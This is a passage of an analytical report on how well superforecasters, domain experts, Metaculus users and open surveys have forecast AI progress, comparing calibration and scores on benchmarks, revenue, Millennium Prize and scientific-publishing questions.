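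In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than subject experts did, although the two groups were about equally accurate across all topics combined. Forecasters on LEAP, the institute's newer panel, have also underestimated progress on at least one benchmark, but the superforecasters no longer consistently predict slower progress than the experts do.

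### Four surprises

The XPT's 169 participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, on subjects from nuclear weapons to renewable energy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that superforecasters and domain experts had assigned to the actual results on four AI questions. Three concern benchmarks: MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions; MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects; and QuALITY, a set of questions about the content of long texts. The fourth concerns when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

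| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The figures presumably give the chance of a score at least as high as the real one or, for the Olympiad, of gold at least as early, because the chance of any exact score is tiny. If so, the ideal average is 50%, since results should fall above and below a calibrated group's median equally often. A group that averaged 90% would have expected far too much progress. The experts' average of 24.6% means they expected too little, and the superforecasters were much further off.

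Forecasting so far ahead was part of the difficulty. Barnett (2021), in *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*, asked Metaculus users to predict what the best MATH score would be by the start of 2025. The best score was 94.8%, and Metaculus displays a community forecast of 95%. But the question stayed open until the day it resolved, so forecasters could watch scores rise almost to the end, while the XPT's participants had to answer in 2022.

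If the Olympiad forecast is treated as a yes-or-no question, the squared errors are

experts: (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84

superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95.

The two errors look similar because both are close to the maximum of 1. The log score separates the groups more clearly, at −2.45 for the experts and −3.77 for the superforecasters. The experts put the odds against gold at about 11 to 1, and the superforecasters put them at about 42 to 1.

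### How much four results can prove

An event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 times, so the Olympiad result alone doesn't show that the superforecasters were badly calibrated. The four results together are stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on how closely they are related.

On each of the four questions, the superforecasters gave at most a 20.1% chance to a result at least as high or as early as the actual one. If the questions were independent, a calibrated group would be surprised this much on all four only 0.16% of the time (0.201⁴). But the same rapid improvement in language models probably contributed to all four results. If a single cause settled all four questions, a calibrated group would be surprised this much 20.1% of the time. The corresponding figures for the experts are 3.6% and 43.5%. The true figures lie between these extremes, so the evidence of miscalibration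 is reasonably strong for the superforecasters but weak for the experts.

The comparison between the groups has the same problem. The experts gave the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the questions are independent, these ratios should be multiplied together, which favors the experts by 65 to 1. If the four outcomes amount to one event, the evidence favors the experts by only about 3 to 1, which isn't much compared with a superforecaster's record on other subjects.

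An earlier test had a similar result. According to Sarma and colleagues, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023 and found that superforecasters on Hypermind, a forecasting platform, underestimated progress the most. Metaculus users and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

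The pattern is more credible because these were different forecasters, although their questions partly overlapped, since MATH was also one of Steinhardt's benchmarks. The second year is stronger evidence than the first because the superforecasters could by then have seen that their earlier forecasts were too low. Since they made the same mistake again, they probably generally underestimated AI, at least in 2023.

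### Why the two groups tied

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of XPT participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The climate questions help explain how the experts lost their advantage. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts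 more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

The experts' better results on AI may therefore have little to do with knowledge of AI. People who choose to work on a technology may expect a lot from it, in which case experts' forecasts will look accurate in any field that happens to move quickly. The AI experts may also have had good reasons for their higher forecasts while the climate experts did not, and two fields are too few to tell which explanation is right. The superforecasters' caution plausibly comes from geopolitics, where most governments survive the year and most feared wars don't break out, so expecting little change is usually right.

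Even a large gap on four questions has a small effect on an average over 38. If all four AI outcomes are scored as yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' squared errors total 3.28 and the experts' 2.33, a difference of 0.025 per question when spread over all 38. The superforecasters could offset this with an average lead of 0.028 on the other 34 questions, which is about the gain from assigning a 2% probability instead of 17% to something that doesn't happen. The institute used a different, standardised measure of accuracy, so this calculation shows only the rough scale.

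Superforecasters and domain experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, the difference between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. Evidently, either expertise and forecasting skill both help, or people with either put more effort into the questions.

### Two simple rules that did as well

Individual participants did not beat two mechanical methods, one that forecasts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

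On a question about an unlikely disaster, "no change" means forecasting 0%. That forecast gets a perfect score whenever the disaster doesn't happen, while a sensible forecast of 3% scores slightly worse. The "no change" rule scores well until the disaster occurs, and three years may be too short for that. On carbon capture, any forecast near zero would have beaten both groups by a wide margin.

On the four AI questions, scores rose more than participants expected, so a rule that predicted no change would have missed by more than they did. The overall average combines questions where the rule works very well with a few where it fails, so it doesn't show that people should forecast no change in AI. A forecaster who expected little change in nuclear arsenals and rapid change in AI benchmarks would have done better than the rule, but would have had to know in advance which questions the rule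 would fail on.

Combining forecasts helped more than expertise did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, enough to move from the 50th percentile to the 84th. Taking the median helps when people err in different directions. For example, if the true value is 10 and three people forecast 4, 9 and 20, their average error is 5.7, but the median misses by only 1. If they instead forecast 2, 4 and 7, all too low, the average error is still 5.7, but the median misses by 6. On AI questions, most participants erred in the same direction.

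The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that the median forecast of 169 selected people, after months of discussion, beat a forecast of "no change", but no evidence that it beat extending the trend. Someone still has to choose which trend to extend, and this method can't be used for an event with no history, such as the publication of an AI-generated paper in a leading journal.

### Accuracy so far and beliefs about the distant future

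One purpose of the tournament was to find out whose long-run forecasts deserve the most trust. If the most accurate forecasters up to 2025 had also shared a view about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, that would have been a reason to take that view more seriously. But the institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

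This is a weaker result than it sounds, because a few dozen questions measure skill imprecisely. Suppose the true correlation between skill and some long-run belief is 0.3, and a person's score in the tournament has a correlation of 0.4 with their skill. The expected correlation in the data is then

0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

With 169 people, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.08 in either direction, so a real relationship of this size could easily go undetected. The scores also cover all subjects, so a participant who was right about AI and wrong about hydrogen would get an average score, even though only the AI result is much help in judging their views on AI.

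The experts' better record on the four AI questions is therefore little help in judging the groups' long-run disagreements about AI. A better test comes in 2030, when the next set of XPT questions resolves. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A No would barely separate the groups, with squared errors of 0.0081 and 0.0001, while a Yes would damage their scores as much as the Olympiad result did.

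### LEAP's early benchmark forecasts

Most of LEAP's questions have deadlines between the end of 2026 and 2040, but some forecasts for AI benchmarks already look too low because models have reached the predicted scores early.

The clearest case is LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which surveyed the panel between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The institute says the question can't now resolve below 33%, even if models do worse on later problem sets. The median expert's forecast for 2026 was therefore at least 19 percentage points too low, and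 a model reached the score expected for 2030 about five years early.

A reader replied that this set had only 15 problems. When the panel made its forecasts, the four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems, or 20%. GPT-5.2 later solved five. On this view, AI as a whole advanced from three problems to five, which is a smaller gain than the best single model's jump from 7% to 33%.

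The reply is a good reason not to read too much into the score, but it doesn't excuse the forecast, which was about the best single model. Luck is a better excuse, because a model that can solve 14% of such problems in the long run would still solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time. If four equally good models each made an independent attempt, the chance that at least one would do so is 18%. The highest score among several leading models therefore reflects luck as well as ability, and forecasters should allow for this when a benchmark has so few problems.

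The panel's longer-term forecasts varied widely. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, nearly twice the median expert's forecast.

LEAP's forecast for FrontierMath was probably off by a similar amount of time. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath's three easier tiers by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the hardest tier. Unless its abilities are very uneven, it would also pass 75% on the easier tiers, which means both forecasts were too low, the public's by more.

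In another wave, panelists forecast METR's "80% time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete four times out of five, which is stricter than the 50% horizon. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

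On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. With more than seven months of the year left, this was above the public's median forecast, 18 minutes below the experts' and 24 minutes below the superforecasters'.

The forecasts imply that the horizon would double roughly every seven months. That is close to the long-run doubling time of 196 days for the 50% horizon, but since 2024 the horizon has doubled every 89 days. Both expert groups seem to have extended the older trend or assumed that the recent one would slow down. Even at the slower rate, a horizon of 3.1 hours in early May would grow to about 7 hours by the end of the year. The forecasts could still be close if METR doesn't publish a longer measurement in time, which is possible because its tasks are almost too easy to measure the strongest models.

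Forecasts of when a model will reach 8 hours look late for the same reason. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. If the Mythos result doubles every 196 days, it would reach 8 hours in early 2027.

A model soon passed the LEAP panel's LiveCodeBench Pro forecast for 2026, and Mythos came close to the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts for METR's horizon before the survey had closed. These results suggest that panelists may give too little weight to how fast models have improved recently. But two questions are weak evidence, and early results are a biased sample of LEAP's forecasts. They can show only that a forecast of the best score was too low, since the score could still rise until the deadline.

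### Superforecasters catch up

On several of LEAP's questions, superforecasters now expect more from AI than experts do. Their forecast for the 8-hour horizon is two years earlier, and their median year for artificial general intelligence is 2047, compared with 2050 for experts. LEAP defines artificial general intelligence as a system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost.

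Those two dates are conditional on a majority of panelists agreeing before 2100 that such a system exists, and both groups gave that an 80% chance. A forecaster with the experts' median views would therefore give a 40% chance of it happening by 2050. The conditional forecast reaches 75% by 2065, and interpolating between 2050 and 2065 puts the same forecaster's 50% point at around 2057.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the same people twice, about nine months apart, how important AI will be by 2040. They answered on a ten-level scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for comparing technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between the groups by about half.

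The same 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, so a change in who took part can't explain the shift. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The superforecasters' larger revision is consistent with people who had started too low learning from the evidence, but it doesn't show that they have now moved far enough.

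Superforecasters may also have been too cautious about AI's ability to forecast. Good Judgment reported that their median forecast was for AI to beat ForecastBench by 2028. But by July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute already expected many newer systems to rank above superforecasters on the benchmark's questions about data.

### What LEAP expects of AI in science

LEAP's second wave is the most relevant to scientific publishing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The table gives the median expert forecast and the range containing the middle half of expert forecasts.

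| Forecast | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Other groups' medians | When the answer is due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves or substantially assists in solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2027 | 10% | 3–20% | Similar | End of 2027 |
| The same by 2030 | 20% | 10–50% | Similar | End of 2030 |
| The same by 2040 | 60% | 30–81% | Similar | End of 2040 |
| Share of physics papers that are "AI-engaged" in 2030 | 25% | 15–50% | Public 20% | After 2030 |
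| Share in materials science | 30% | 15–60% | Public 20% | After 2030 |
| Share in medicine | 30% | 20–50% | Public 24% | After 2030 |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2030 | 5% | 2–10% | Similar | After 2030 |
| The same in 2040 | 25% | 10–50% | Superforecasters 45%, public 15% | After 2040 |

The forecast for the Millennium Prize question depends heavily on the resolution criteria. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains his approach to the question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognizes the solution. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. For AI to have "substantially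 assisted", a panel of five specialists would have to agree that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

The two-year wait nearly rules out a Yes by 2027, because the solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. Even a correct proof published in October 2026 could not count before October 2028, and the only prize awarded so far came more than seven years after the solution. Mayland therefore gave a Yes by 2027 a 2% chance. The median expert gave it 10%, and a quarter of experts gave it 20% or more, so many of them either missed the rule or ignored it. This will have little effect on the median expert's score, since a 10% forecast has a squared error of 0.01 if the answer is No. But Mayland gained an advantage by reading the rules, which required no knowledge of mathematics or AI.

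For 2030, past progress suggests a low probability. A solution would have to appear by the end of 2028, about 3.3 years after the survey. Mathematicians have solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize began, and at that rate the chance of another solution in 3.3 years is about 12%. Mayland objects that most of the problems are much older than the prize, with an average age of about 100 years. Seven problems at that age make 700 problem-years with one solution, which gives the remaining six a combined chance of about 3%. Both figures include solutions without AI, so the experts, at 20%, are already assuming that AI will speed up progress considerably. Mayland said 40%, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested in early 2025 that his company might be about a year and a half from solving one of the problems.

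Several panelists justified low forecasts by pointing out that AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, but that figure was out of date within about a year. Others argued that solving a Millennium problem requires new concepts, while a test requires only known techniques. That argument is still reasonable, because GPT-6 Astra could solve few of the selected Erdős problems.

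Panelists also interpreted "substantially assist" differently. Those with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful help, while those with low forecasts tended to count AI's help only if the solution would have been impossible without it. The median of 20% could therefore combine forecasts from people who agree about AI but read the question differently. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) avoids this ambiguity by requiring the AI to work independently. It also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal instead of the Clay Institute's verdict. In June 2026, its 17 forecasters gave a 26.5% chance of this happening before 2030, which is higher than the LEAP experts' 20% even though the AI has to do more. The easier recognition requirement and nine more months of AI progress could both have contributed.

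Drug discovery is one of the few subjects on which superforecasters were much more optimistic than experts. Their median forecast for AI-discovered drugs' share of sales in 2040 was 45%, compared with the experts' 25%. Experts who gave low forecasts cited the approval process, which often takes over ten years, and doubted that early successes in small trials would last. Superforecasters usually stress such delays more than experts do, so their higher forecast is surprising. Some of the gap may come from disagreement among panelists about whether "AI-discovered" includes drugs found with older statistical methods.

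The panel also predicted which cognitive limitations would still hold AI back in 2030. *Introducing LEAP* explains that the organisers first asked panelists to name AI's limitations in their own words, then turned the most common answers into a forecasting question. The median expert expected 55% of the expert panel to call poor "metacognition" (knowing what one doesn't know, and learning from it) a serious limitation at the end of 2030, 50% to say the same of a limited ability to generalise, and 30% to say it of shallow reasoning. If the experts are right, AI will reason well about familiar problems before it can reliably judge its own work, and writing papers requires both. As with LEAP's question on scenarios, these are predictions of how the panel will vote, and they don't show how sure each expert was.

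The forecasts about AI-engaged papers seem closest to the subject of AI-generated papers, but they cover papers that use or discuss AI, whether or not AI wrote them. An earlier study identified these papers from their abstracts, and the question will be resolved by repeating that study with papers from 2030. In 2022 the share was about 3% across the three fields. To reach 30% by 2030, it would have to grow by about 33% a year, compared with 6–7% a year from 1985 to 2022. Many panelists who gave high forecasts noted that most of the earlier growth came after 2015, so the long-run average understates the recent pace.

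The count could also fall short because authors come to see AI as too ordinary to mention. One panelist compared it to the use of a computer, which authors no longer report in an abstract. Publishers increasingly require authors to disclose AI use, but the disclosure usually goes in the body of the paper, and this method searches only abstracts. The count would include a medical study that trains a network to read X-rays, even if people wrote every word, but would miss an AI-generated paper on another medical topic if its abstract didn't mention AI. It would also exclude the papers by systems from Sakana AI, Autoscience and Intology, because the question doesn't cover computer science.

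## How well have forecasting platforms, open surveys and dated targets done on AI?

LEAP's questions about AI-engaged papers won't resolve until after 2030, but Metaculus users have been forecasting simpler counts of AI papers since 2019, and many of those questions have resolved. On most of the resolved questions, forecasters expected too many papers. The counts include papers whether people or AI wrote them, but they still show how well a crowd can predict what researchers will publish.

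### Forecasting the number of papers

The arXiv forecast for 2019 was easier to make than its error of about 1% suggests. Tamay's question opened on 12 August and closed on 31 October, so its 42 forecasters could count most of the year's papers before answering. If papers appeared evenly through the year, about 4,500 were still to come in the two months after the question closed. The miss of 350 was 8% of those, which is still fairly accurate.

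A larger test was a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, for which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions in 2019. Forecasters competed for prize money, and the deadlines ranged from six months to more than six years away. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 questions that had clear outcomes by June 2023. Every question about papers was about how many in some subfield of machine learning would appear on arXiv before a given date. Forecasters expected too many papers and too much growth in computing power, but too little progress on benchmarks. Their forecasts of economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but chance could explain the error.

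To test for bias, Prieto found where each result fell in the crowd's final forecast, on a scale from 0 to 1. He reversed the scale for measures where lower numbers mean more progress, such as perplexity (how badly a language model predicts text), so a high position always meant more progress than expected. He then used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the positions were spread evenly, as an unbiased crowd's should be. The test finds the largest gap between the actual and expected shares of positions below any given point. With 69 questions, the gap must exceed about 16 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5% level.

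Prieto found no significant gap across all the questions combined, because the errors cancelled out. Suppose every benchmark result falls in the upper half of the crowd's forecast distribution, and an equal number of paper counts all fall in the lower half. Together, the results can be spread evenly across the whole distribution, even though the crowd guessed too low on benchmarks and too high on papers. When Prieto separated the categories, the 95% confidence interval for benchmarks did not overlap with the intervals for papers or computing power.

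He doubts that the paper counts are a good measure of AI progress. Over six months, the number of new preprints in a subfield may depend more on the conference calendar than on growth, since authors tend to post papers around deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after. AI tools have since made papers much quicker to write, and submissions to ICLR rose 68% in one year. A forecaster who lowers every paper-count forecast today to correct for the old bias could easily end up too low.

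### A weaker score than usual

The tournament's forecasts also scored worse than numerical forecasts on Metaculus usually do. The log score for these questions compares the height of the forecast curve at the true value with that of a flat curve over the whole permitted range. A flat forecast scores zero, and higher scores are better. The average score was 0.701 in the tournament and 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site. If the score uses natural logarithms, the tournament's curves were typically about twice as high as the flat curve at the true value, while those for the site as a whole were about nine times as high. About 70% of the tournament's forecasts beat the flat curve.

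Prieto suggests that the questions were harder or that they attracted less careful work despite the prizes. The range of answers each question allowed could also matter. If a question allows answers up to a million when everyone knows the result will be below 100,000, any sensible forecast gains 2.3 points (the natural logarithm of 10) without any skill. If the tournament's ranges were about a quarter as wide as usual, that would account for the whole difference.

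When the crowd's median forecast was too high, the true value was usually below the forecast's 10th percentile as well. If the crowd had been well calibrated, this would have happened only one time in five. Accuracy did not depend on the number of forecasters, which ranged from 25 to 100, or on how long before the outcome the question closed. That is mildly reassuring about the Metaculus question on AI-written papers in the top 50 journals, which has 23 forecasters and a distant deadline.

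Prieto also looked at an earlier Metaculus series from late 2019 and early 2020, in which top forecasters and AI safety experts took part. Their average score was 1.766 on 11 numerical questions, and their forecasts showed no bias. Eleven questions are too few to credit the participants for this result, since the questions may have been easier.

The choice of platform can also matter. Steinhardt notes in *AI forecasting two years in* that Hypermind forecasters had more information than Metaculus users because Hypermind's forecasts closed a month later, after he had published his own. The MMLU result was still far outside the range the Hypermind forecasters had predicted.

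### Were the yes-or-no forecasts any better than chance?

In March 2023, people disagreed publicly about how well Metaculus users had forecast AI. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (2023) reported that the users' Brier score was 0.237 on yes-or-no questions about AI, compared with 0.126 on all subjects. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so the AI forecasts looked close to worthless.

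Metaculus replied that this score came from a small subset of its AI questions. Its own analysis covered 64 yes-or-no questions, which had 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people, and 88 numerical questions. It also scored the "Metaculus Prediction", which gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the combined forecast away from the middle.

| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | Continuous ranked probability score, 88 numerical questions |
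|---|---|---|
| Community | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline (50%, or a flat curve) | 0.250 | 0.172 |

Lower is better in both columns. Metaculus argues that 0.207 is a respectable score for hard questions. Somebody who says 71% and is perfectly calibrated can expect

0.71 × 0.29 ≈ 0.206,

so the community did about as well as a perfect forecaster would on questions where nobody could be more than 71% sure. In a simulation that assumed the community was perfectly calibrated, it would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. This shows that the score is compatible with good calibration. But 64 questions can't rule out fairly poor calibration either, and Metaculus doesn't claim that they do.

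The 50% baseline is also easy to beat if most questions resolve the same way. Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, therefore compared Metaculus with a forecaster who knows only how often earlier questions in the same category resolved Yes and applies Laplace's rule of succession to that record. On AI questions, this forecaster scored 0.248, hardly better than predicting 50% every time. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) gives Metaculus' score in this comparison as 0.160, which is clearly better, though by a smaller margin than on other subjects.

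So the same site's record on AI appears as 0.237, 0.207, 0.182 or 0.160, depending on which questions and which combined forecast are scored. The score also depends on when forecasts are scored. According to a comment below *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, the site-wide score was 0.126 averaged over each question's life but 0.092 for the forecasts standing at resolution, when the answer is often obvious. The lifetime average is the better guide to how far to trust a forecast for 2028, though it still includes the easy final weeks.

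Metaculus' main point is that its users knew something about AI. I find this convincing, especially on numerical questions, where chance would almost never produce so large a lead over the flat curve. But the crowd's worst forecasts on those questions were overconfident, as one of the reply's authors conceded in the comments, and pushing them further from the middle made them worse. Prieto found the same overconfidence in the tournament.

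### The AI Digest survey for 2025

All those scores date from 2023. More recently, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran an open survey on what would happen by the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and that 421 people took part. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results.

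| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
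| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Where the table gives two starting scores, the second is from OpenAI's o3 model, announced while the survey was open.

These are good forecasts, particularly for quantities that were changing so fast. But the FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly because errors cancelled out. The median of forecasts made before o3's announcement was about 30% below the eventual score, the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it, and the combined median happened to fall almost exactly on it. The 24% that respondents saw for o3 was OpenAI's own measurement, whereas Epoch AI, which measured the final score, had got at most 18.7% for o3.

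On Cybench, many respondents expected companies to withhold high scores, because a model that is good at cybersecurity tasks might attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents' forecasts were too high. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems were holding scores down, but OpenAI's February 2026 audit found that at least 82 of the 500 problems had tests that reject correct solutions. Faulty tests may therefore explain some of the forecasters' error.

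About a third of the respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the result. Across the five benchmarks and two other questions, 77% of these ranges contained it, close to the ideal 80%. However, this figure is based on only seven outcomes, and the share varied from 58% to 87% between questions.

The 58% was for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, but revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8. The outdated starting figure explains only part of the miss, since growth by a factor of 3.4 from the correct figure would have given $21.8 billion.

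But respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the average squared error was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by forecasting 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category. As with AI authors at NeurIPS, forecasters had to predict an organisation's decisions as well as what AI could do.

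### Who answered, and whether they were right to be optimistic

AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through X and its newsletter. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey in December 2024, while AI Digest's survey was also open, gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2042.

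Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 forecast the benchmarks at least as well as those who expected it sooner. Their average score was slightly higher, but a difference that large would arise by chance 39% of the time. The optimists' good year on benchmarks is therefore weak support for the earlier date. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario AI 2027, does treat it as support, while calling that inference naive. People who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree about whether those tests measure anything that leads to such a machine.

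The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra came third among the forecasters. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

The results differed from those of Prieto's tournament, in which forecasters had underestimated benchmarks and slightly overestimated economic measures. The comparison is limited because the forecasters were different and the AI Digest questions covered only the year ahead. Still, a forecaster who had lowered every economic forecast because of the 2023 results would have done even worse on revenue in 2025.

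### Early results for 2026

AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. It closed the survey on 25 January 2026 and can't resolve most of the questions before the end of the year.

Cotra has already checked some of her separate forecasts. In mid-January, she chose two tasks in each of five areas, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing one by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the other. The harder mathematics task was to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science to publish. This is one of the few scored forecasts about the quality of an AI-generated paper, and it doesn't require anyone to accept the paper.

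In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she says she first counted this forecast as beaten, after AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs. Other people then objected that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. She now calls the outcome ambiguous but says the forecast feels beaten "in spirit", because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. Her squared error is 0.64 if the milestone counts as met and 0.04 if it doesn't.

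The objection is good, since she specified a paper. Most journals would reject a correct proof written in a form that only a computer can follow, however important the result. But this obstacle is much smaller than the one she had in mind when she wrote 20%.

AI has clearly done her easier mathematics task, solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, since several systems got full marks. By mid-August, she considered two of the ten tasks clearly done, one probably done, and the one on mathematics papers ambiguous. That count is unremarkable, since her probabilities add up to an expected five tasks by the end of December. She still judges that milestones are arriving 30–50% faster than she predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead and planning real events, such as a wedding, about on schedule.

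She used two language models to help decide which tasks AI had managed, and their answers sometimes differed. According to one, an AI agent had probably organised a child's birthday party somewhere without anyone reporting it. She accepted the other's answer that this probably hadn't happened yet.

### When forecasters grade themselves

Cotra's difficulty is common among people who grade their own forecasts. They know which reading of the words would make them right, and can favor it without being dishonest. The annual State of AI Report (2026) has a long record of self-graded forecasts. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them.

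One 2024 prediction directly about publishing was that a major machine learning conference or workshop would accept a paper generated by an AI scientist. The report's scorecard, *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), marks this as a hit because an ICLR workshop had accepted a paper by The AI Scientist-v2. But Sakana AI withdrew that paper before any formal decision. The verdict is probably still right, because workshops accepted several of Carl's papers the same spring and ACL accepted Zochi's. The prediction deserves credit for naming the kind of event and the year, but it has no Brier score because it came without a probability.

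A year later, the report predicted that AI agents would make a meaningful scientific discovery, taking it from hypothesis to paper. It later graded the prediction "partial", because several groups had reported discoveries but there was no broad agreement that they were significant.

Of 69 predictions since 2018, the report counts 33 as hits, 13 as partials and 23 as misses. The success rate is 48% if partials count as misses and 67% if they count as hits. For the ten predictions from 2025, five of which were partials, the range is 20% to 70%. According to the report, readers should treat partials with suspicion.

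Some full hits are doubtful too. According to the scorecard, the 2024 edition broadened a prediction about a large company and AI chips to "acquires or builds", and it counts as a hit, although the report says it never edits a prediction after publishing it. The original wording can also be a problem. One open prediction for the coming year is simply "AGI 2027", which leaves it almost entirely up to the graders to decide what counts as a hit.

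Outside graders have less reason to be generous than forecasters who grade themselves. *2025 in AI predictions* collects statements, most of them judged by someone other than the forecaster. It marks as false Aidan McLau's 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, which gives a squared error of 0.36. It rates Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then "mostly false". An outside grader still has to interpret a phrase like "smarter than any single human", and bold public claims are a poor sample of what forecasters believe.

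### AI 2027, graded by its authors

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over the programming at a leading company and then speeding up research until, by the end of 2027, it is far more capable than people. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland says that he and his colleagues tried to make the scenario as plausible as they could while including so much detail. The timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

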